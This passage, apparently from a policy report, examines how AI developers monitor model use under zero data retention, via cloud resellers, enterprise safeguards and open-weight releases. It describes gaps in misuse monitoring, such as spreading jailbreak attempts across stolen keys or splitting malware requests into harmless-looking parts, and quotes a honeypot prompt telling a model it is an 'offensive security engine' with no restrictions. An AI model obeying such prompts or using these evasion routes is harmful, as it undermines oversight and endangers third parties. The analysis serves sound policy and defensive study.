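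The June requirement applied even to customers who already had zero retention. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a consultant who said businesses had an "almost allergic reaction". OpenAI responded in August by promising to keep offering zero retention for its frontier models. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, which searches for misuse across requests without showing the text to OpenAI's staff.

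Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September, and let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention until the system was ready. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that it entered public beta in late November.

### When a cloud company resells the model

When businesses use Claude through a cloud provider, the service they choose determines whether Anthropic or the provider processes their data. With Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic processes the data under the same retention rules as its own API. With Amazon Bedrock, Amazon processes the data, and Anthropic refers customers to Amazon's terms. Google Cloud likewise offers one version of Claude that Anthropic manages and another that Google manages. In Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic processes the data.

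The 30-day requirement for Anthropic's most powerful models applies on all these platforms, but on Bedrock and Google's own platform, the text stays in the cloud company's environment. Although the text may be useful evidence after a serious incident, Anthropic can't simply add it to its usage studies.

This also makes it harder to keep abusers out. Anthropic might not recognize a banned user who returned through Bedrock, because Amazon would hold both the text and the account details.

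### Which safety checks survive zero retention

A real-time check examines a request while the model is handling it and can block the reply, so it doesn't require a log. Later analysis needs stored text, either to compare requests or for a person to review.

| Check | What it requires | With zero retention |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a dangerous request | The text of that request, briefly | Still works |
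| Reviewing a flagged exchange | Stored text of that exchange | Anthropic may keep flagged text; OpenAI may keep only certain images |
| Finding patterns across requests | Stored text of many requests | Works only if the customer stores the text and lets automated systems search it |
| Grouping conversations by topic, as Clio does | Stored text of many conversations | Not possible |
| Searching old conversations for a newly discovered fault | Stored text from before the discovery | Not possible |

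OpenAI's older checks for zero-retention customers assess each interaction separately, according to *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026). They can stop someone who openly asks for malware but may miss someone who asks for it in harmless-looking parts. Anthropic keeps its safety classifiers' results even when it doesn't keep the text, according to its privacy guidance. It could therefore see that an account had received 50 flags in a week, but might not be able to tell what the flagged requests had in common.

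Even a 30-day retention period can be too short. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach in its internal records. If a customer's agent had caused the breach through the API, OpenAI would normally have deleted the log more than three weeks before anyone looked for it, unless a safety system had flagged it.

### What each major study covers

These limits help to explain why published research describes consumers much better than businesses.

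| Study | Main data | API and business use |
|---|---|---|
| Clio's research runs | Free and Pro conversations with Claude | None; some safety runs include first-party API traffic |
| Anthropic's 2026 pilot | Consumer conversations in Claude.ai and Claude Code | None |
| Anthropic Economic Index | Claude conversations | First-party API since September 2025; no traffic through resellers |
| Anthropic's Claude Code study | About 400,000 interactive sessions | No sessions that ran without a user present |
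| OpenAI Signals | Individual ChatGPT accounts | Separate figures for organizations |
| OpenAI's replay study | ChatGPT conversations | None |
| Google's ATLAS | Gemini app, AI Mode and unpaid API use | Number of paid API requests by country |

ATLAS includes the content of unpaid API requests, which probably come disproportionately from hobbyists and programmers trying out the service. It uses paid requests only to compare countries. ATLAS also omits Google's office software, Workspace, and Iscenko and colleagues warn that business use may be underrepresented.

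### What the partial views show

In November 2025, API use was more concentrated on a few tasks than use of the Claude app, according to Anthropic:

| Share of records or conversations | Claude app | First-party API |
|---|---|---|
| Ten most common tasks | 24% | 32% |
| Computer and mathematical tasks | 34% | 46% |
| Correcting errors in software | 6% | 10% |

Some of this gap may come from coding agents that split each job into many requests. Three months earlier, the ten most common tasks made up 28% of API records. Since then, businesses may have focused more on uses that worked well, or their agents may have started making more requests per job.

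Office and administrative tasks rose by 3 percentage points over the same period, to 13% of API records. Anthropic suggests that businesses were automating routine work such as managing email and processing documents. That is plausible, since most API use is automated, but a few large customers alone could have caused the rise. A count of the companies using Claude for each task would show how widespread the change was.

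Some API use is personal. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic found that personal use was less common in the API than in the app, but rose at weekends in both.

OpenAI reports business use through Enterprise Signals, which it says tracks adoption across industries and business functions, including work done by agents. Adding these figures to those for individuals would not give a complete picture of AI use for work, because employees also use personal accounts.

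Anthropic studied how people work with agents in Claude Code, using sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged who had made them. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

Over those seven months, fixing broken code also fell from 33% to 19% of sessions, while writing and data analysis together doubled from about 10% to 20%. Anthropic estimated what each task would cost on a freelance marketplace and found that the average rose by 27%, although it considers these estimates too rough to take literally.

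The agent did more per prompt, and succeeded more often, for people who seemed to know their subject. Each prompt from a novice led to about five actions, compared with 12 for an expert. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if Claude judged that the user had achieved their goal and the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests. After adjusting for the kind of work and its estimated value, 15% of novices' sessions met this standard, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate expertise.

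Evidence of this kind makes coding sessions easier to judge than ordinary chats. But Claude also rated the user's expertise from the same transcript, partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly could make a competent person look like a novice. Passing tests also do not show whether anyone later used the code.

An earlier Anthropic study of autonomy in Claude Code tracked how long the agent ran and how often people let it act without approving each step. The June edition of the Economic Index compared how much Claude decided for itself in different products. On a scale from 1 to 5, Claude's autonomy was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more on the same tasks.

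A difference between products remained when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same model. This suggests that the product affects how people use AI, so findings from chat may not hold for a company's own agents. The Claude Code study doesn't resolve this because it leaves out sessions that run without a user present, which Anthropic says make up a substantial share of activity.

### Monitoring by the customer

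With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a customer can keep the text in its own cloud storage under its own encryption keys. Automated systems search a rolling window of requests for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberweapons or the use of stolen passwords. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that alerts go to the customer, whose staff investigate them.

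OpenAI's system also searches text that the customer controls, but OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert and can use them to decide whether to act against an account. The customer can see the full alert and may share the text with OpenAI to appeal.

This should work well when the customer is the victim. A company whose API key has been stolen wants to stop the thief, and it can easily recognize requests that have nothing to do with its business. In the hacking campaign against 42 organizations, the attacker used stolen keys for a month, so faster alerts could have helped considerably.

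The arrangement is weaker when the customer is responsible for the misuse, because its staff may have little reason to investigate their own employer. OpenAI could at least respond to repeated severe alerts, whereas in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the customer's people "take it from there".

Someone who uses many customers' accounts is also harder to catch. If an attacker spread 500 jailbreak attempts evenly across keys stolen from 50 customers, each customer would see only ten. OpenAI could compare the resulting alerts, but their category and severity might not be enough to connect them.

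### Identity checks, reporting and intermediaries

Customers must apply for zero retention, which gives both developers a chance to find out who those customers are. Anthropic's API also lets customers submit profiles of their own clients without any prompts. Better identity checks would make it harder for a banned person to open another account, but would do little about stolen keys or mistakes made by an honest company's agent.

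A duty to report incidents could help developers learn about mistakes. OpenAI makes customers with zero data retention responsible for their users' behaviour and for any reporting the law requires. But the AI incident laws in California and the EU discussed earlier mainly require reports from developers, so a business whose agent damages another company's data may not have to tell the model's developer. A contract could require the business to describe serious incidents without handing over transcripts. The developer would then learn about some failures it could not observe, but only those that customers noticed and were willing to admit.

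Intermediaries often see the most of how a model is used. A company that sells a coding agent can connect all 40 requests in the invoice job and record whether the programmer accepted the change. It also serves many businesses, so it may notice a fault that looks like bad luck to any one of them. Some intermediaries publish usage statistics, including OpenRouter, which passes requests to models from many developers. However, intermediaries have also made confidentiality promises, and a company that competes with Claude Code may not want to help Anthropic improve it.

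### Confidentiality and safety

Businesses have good reasons to want zero retention. Their requests may contain legal advice, patients' records or unpublished financial results, which outside reviewers may have no right to see. If Anthropic stores this text, a business may have to notify its clients and change its contracts with them.

Some executives also fear that AI developers will use what they learn to compete with their companies. OpenAI and Anthropic say they don't train on business data without permission, but developers can learn from logs without training on them. A court can also demand the logs, as in the New York Times case.

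Customers can accept risks to their own business, but not on behalf of strangers whom an attacker or a faulty agent might harm. This is a strong argument for some monitoring, at least of the most capable models, but it doesn't follow that developers must hold the logs. If developers insist on holding them, some businesses will move to open-weight models on their own computers, where the developers can't run even real-time checks.

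Storing the text with the customer therefore seems a reasonable compromise for detecting serious misuse. Developers could make exceptions for the few customers who cause the most concern. OpenAI already reserves the right to keep and review flagged text when investigating severe risks, but it must first notify the customer in writing. That notice could allow an honest company to help find the culprit among its users, but it would also give a dishonest company time to move elsewhere.

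The larger loss is information about ordinary failures. Both new systems search mainly for dangerous activity, but iterative deployment also depends on finding problems that nobody expected. The same systems could measure broader patterns inside the customer's storage, such as how often an agent deletes a file without permission, and return only a total with added noise. This would reveal much less than a log, but businesses that fear competition from AI developers may still object, since the totals could show which uses of AI are worth copying.

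## What is known about the use of open-weight models

A developer that releases a model's weights learns almost nothing directly about how people use them. The weights are files of numbers that a program combines with the user's text to calculate a reply, which it can do without an internet connection. If a lawyer downloads a model to her laptop and asks it to summarize a contract, the developer does not see the prompt or the reply and does not learn whether the summary was accurate.

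Some software for running models sends data elsewhere. Ganglani (2026), in *Local LLM Privacy Risk*, inspected the network traffic of Ollama, a popular program for running models at home, and listed telemetry from client apps as one of three real leaks. But such data would normally go to the app's maker, not the model's developer.

### Copies that nobody can recall

OpenAI could withdraw the sycophantic version of GPT-4o in about a day because everyone used the copy on its servers. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version and delete the old one, but people who already have the old files can keep using and sharing them. *Darwin Family* (2026), which introduces a set of reasoning models, reports about 33,000 downloads from the official pages by April 2026 and about 64,000 downloads of versions that other people had converted and uploaded. If the developers deleted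 their own files, the converted versions, which account for about two thirds of these downloads, would still be online.

Few people who run these models seem to install updates. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked servers running versions of the Ollama software with any of five known security flaws. By February 2026, at most 2.9% had upgraded at the same internet address, and between 30% and 65% had disappeared. Some of those that disappeared may have upgraded and moved to a new address. These figures cover updates to the software rather than the model weights, but the same people would have to replace a faulty model.

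The share of servers running an outdated version with one particular flaw fell from 61% to 41% in two months, mostly because new servers came online with newer software. Someone who saw only the falling share might wrongly conclude that people were installing the fix on existing servers.

### Use through a hosting company

Many people use open-weight models through a company that runs them on its own computers and charges by the token. That company receives every prompt, so it can keep logs and ban abusers much as OpenAI does. The model's developer sees none of this unless it is also the host, as DeepSeek is for people who use its own app.

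Some hosting companies publish how many tokens they process. In early November, Fireworks said it was handling more than 40 trillion a day for customers' customized models alone, according to *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026). Lambert had not seen Amazon or Microsoft report their open-weight traffic separately. He calls all the available measures of adoption "incredibly imprecise" and describes some of the startups' figures as marketing.

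### Downloads and derived models

Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, publishes download counts. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) used them to track about 1,500 language models. These had 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026, six times as many as a year earlier. Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 942 million and Meta's Llama models for 476 million. The report also mentions a total of more than 3 billion, perhaps because the lower figure leaves out unexplained spikes in the older data.

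A download here means any request for a model's files, so download counts can overstate or understate how much a model is used. Suppose a software company tests its code with model A 50 times a day, and each test downloads a new copy. That adds 1,500 downloads in 30 days, although nobody reads the model's output. If a hospital downloads model B once and installs it on a server that 4,000 employees use, that counts as one download. Removing sudden spikes from the data would not correct this distortion, because the software company's 50 downloads a day are steady.

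Automated downloads particularly inflate the figures for small models, which are quick to fetch and take little compute to test. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters make up about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked.

Another measure is the number of derived models, which people make by training an existing model further. Qwen was the basis for 69% of new derived models in February 2026. Making a derived model takes more effort than downloading a model, so it is better evidence that someone is building on the original. But the count includes only models that people upload to Hugging Face and label with their origin, so it misses private versions, such as one a bank makes for itself. Spam also distorted the figures for June 2024. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads were of models at least two rounds of changes removed from the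 original.

### What OpenRouter's figures cover

Intermediaries such as OpenRouter can measure actual use. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, analyzed metadata for more than 100 trillion tokens. Open-weight models handled about a third of the tokens by late 2025.

OpenRouter used a classifier to sort about 0.25% of prompts by use, reading at most the first 1,000 characters of each. The sample came from users who had agreed to the analysis in return for lower prices, so it probably underrepresents businesses with confidential data. Role-play, which included everything the classifier labelled as adult content, made up about 52% of the tokens for open-weight models, and programming made up 15% to 20%. For Chinese open-weight models, role-play made up about 33%, less than programming and technology combined.

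Traffic has since grown sharply. OpenRouter processed 252 trillion tokens in the week of 23 to 29 November 2026, and a single DeepSeek model accounted for 100 trillion of them, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek刷新纪录！中国大模型周调用量是海外模型9倍*). Chinese models in the top ten processed nine times as many tokens as American ones, but the ranking groups models by country, not by whether their weights are available. On another gateway, run by the software company Vercel, open-weight models processed 56% of tokens in August (Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*).

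The main problem with these figures is that they count tokens. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* warns that token counts do not measure requests, users or spending. A coding agent can use more tokens in an afternoon than a casual user does in a year. Cheap models also attract bulk work, which raises their token counts. When OpenRouter ranks models by spending on writing code, seven of the top ten come from outside China.

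OpenRouter also covers only part of the market. At 40 trillion tokens a day, Fireworks's customized models alone would process 280 trillion a week, more than all the traffic on OpenRouter in late November. Neither figure includes models that people run on their own computers. Aubakirova and colleagues note that the models people most often run themselves are small, so use of small models could be growing even as their share on OpenRouter falls.

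### Scans for exposed servers

Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, and it requires no password. If the owner opens it to the internet, anyone can list the installed models, use them or add new ones. Researchers find these servers by contacting every IPv4 address, the older and more common kind of internet address, and requesting a list of models from each one that responds. They do not see anyone's prompts.

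The totals differ widely. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* and Xu and colleagues counted every address they saw over many months, whereas KIberblick's *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026) reports a one-day scan by the security company Rapid7.

| Scan | Period | Exposed Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|
| SentinelLABS and Censys | 293 days | 175,108, including a lasting core of 23,000 |
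| Xu and colleagues | February 2025 to February 2026 | 152,137 in total; 16,059 on the last day |
| Rapid7, reported by KIberblick | 10 November 2026 | 7,675 |

The totals in the first two rows greatly overestimate how many servers are exposed at once. Xu and colleagues saw 26% of addresses on only one day, and a computer whose address changes can be counted several times. The Rapid7 figure does not prove that exposure has fallen since February, because the methods may differ. *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* (Underhill, 2026) reports that exposed AI tools of all kinds increased by more than 60% in nine months.

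Scans miss most careful users, because private laptops and company servers behind firewalls don't respond to them. An installed model may also be unused, or someone other than the owner may have installed it. Rapid7 found signs of outside access on 55% of the servers, including models that strangers had apparently added. The most common model in the year-long study was a tiny version of SmolLM2, found on about 6,400 servers a day by January 2026. Xu and colleagues think people set up such servers and then leave them alone, but intruders testing the servers could have installed some of the copies.

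The three measures rank different models first. Qwen leads in downloads, DeepSeek on OpenRouter and Llama on exposed servers, although the scans' Llama figure seems to include similarly designed models from other companies, such as Mistral. Lambert and Brand say that downloads correlate strongly with other data on use. That is true of the broad shift from American to Chinese models, but downloads are a poor guide to how much people use a particular model.

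### Surveys and shared conversations

Researchers can use surveys to ask people whom downloads and scans cannot identify, such as the lawyer, what they use a model for. But surveys of developers miss most of the people who use what the developers build. The hospital's 4,000 employees may not know which model answers their questions, or that it has open weights.

Voluntarily shared conversations would be more informative, but few come from local models. The donated histories that researchers use to check company figures come mainly from ChatGPT, where users can export all their chats at once. Someone running a local model would have to find the saved chats on their computer, if the program kept any. LMSYS-Chat-1M includes conversations with open-weight models, but many come from people comparing chatbots.

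### Evidence of misuse

Most of what is known about misuse comes from victims, security companies, and systems that police have seized or owners have left exposed. Much of the recent evidence concerns LLMjacking, the unauthorized use of someone else's model. Markovic (2026) reports in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* that attackers have built an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal login details and mine cryptocurrency.

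Vectoral, a fraud-detection company, set up decoy servers in late October to see who would try to use them. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) reports 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses in four weeks. The first malicious request arrived within five hours. One visitor told the model that it was an "offensive security engine" with no safety restrictions. But only about 6% of the addresses ever sent a request for a model to generate anything. About three quarters of the requests only checked what was available, so the total is a poor measure of how much harmful text people wanted.

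SentinelLABS found at least 201 servers with standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards. That is about one in 900 of the servers it saw, though the scan could detect only instructions that a server exposed. People also use such instructions to write fiction, so they do not prove criminal intent.

These methods cannot detect someone who misuses a model on their own computer. Companies have learned of some cases, such as the Chinese "cyber special operations" and Mali's surveillance platform, because the people involved also used a hosted model. If they had used only local models, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would have had any record of them.

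To compare the evidence, suppose a fraudster has a model write 5,000 phishing emails, and one victim takes hers to the police.

| Question | If he used a hosted model | If he used downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Did a model write the email? | The log can confirm it | Often impossible to tell |
| What else did he ask for? | The log contains his other requests | Only his computer may have a record |
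| Who were the other targets? | His drafts may name them | Other victims have to come forward |
| Who is he? | The account may include payment details and an IP address | The email and the stolen money may offer clues |
| Can the developer stop him? | It can ban him, though he may return | No |

A company's chat log helps only if the company kept it and someone reads it. Police may find equally informative chats saved on a fraudster's laptop, but they already have a suspect by the time they seize it.

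### What outsiders gain

Although developers lose feedback when they release open weights, outsiders can study the model itself. A researcher can run the same version thousands of times, examine its internal calculations and repeat a test years later without asking the developer. The company behind a hosted model may change or withdraw it during a study. Even with open weights, outsiders lack some of the information they need to explain a fault. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none provided the details about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

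Researchers can measure how often a model fails on prompts they choose, but not how often people encounter those failures, because nobody knows how many messages people send to local models. The failures may also continue long after the developer publishes a correction, because old copies remain in use.

Local use also protects privacy better than any of the methods companies apply to their logs. The lawyer's contract never reaches the developer, so the developer cannot leak it, analyze it or hand it to a court. For many users this is the main reason to run a model themselves. This protection depends on keeping the server off the public internet. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that only 2% of the 36,769 exposed AI endpoints in one scan required a login.

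The lost feedback may not matter much for ordinary faults. If a model translates Portuguese badly, customers of hosting companies will notice too, and researchers can test for it. The loss is more serious for deliberate misuse, because people with something to hide have good reason to run the model locally.

### Reporting by hosts and opt-in telemetry

SentinelLABS argues that monitoring after release and coordinated responses to misuse become critical when a few labs produce models that people run everywhere. Hosting companies could help by reporting, for each model, the number of customers, the main uses, the most common faults and the number of accounts they banned for abuse, leaving out figures for small groups. The developer could use these reports to improve its next version without seeing any conversations.

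Hosts may not want competitors to know which models are growing, and some have promised not to store or analyze customers' text. A host that looks hard for abuse would report more of it than one that barely looks, so voluntary reporting could make the more responsible company look worse. The reports would also be hard to add up, because both OpenRouter and the hosting company it passes a request to could count that request. Common definitions and an independent auditor would help, but people could still avoid the reporting system by running the model themselves.

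A simpler option is for cloud companies to warn customers whose model servers are open to the internet. In the study by Xu and colleagues, ten providers accounted for 47% of the exposed servers, weighted by how long each server stayed visible. A provider could find these servers without reading any prompts. Hundreds of new addresses appear every day, so it would have to keep checking and sending warnings.

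Opt-in telemetry could collect data from some people who run models locally. A program such as Ollama could ask permission to send the model's name, its version and the user's ratings, but not the text of prompts or responses. People who run models locally for privacy may refuse even that, so the volunteers would not be typical. OpenRouter persuades some users to share data by offering a discount, which a free program cannot do. Criminals would decline, and anyone could alter the program to send false reports because it runs on the user's own computer.

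Such telemetry would therefore be much better at finding common faults than misuse. The same program could also tell users when a developer has withdrawn or corrected a model. It could download a public list of faulty versions and check it on the user's computer, so the developer would not need to know who had which model.
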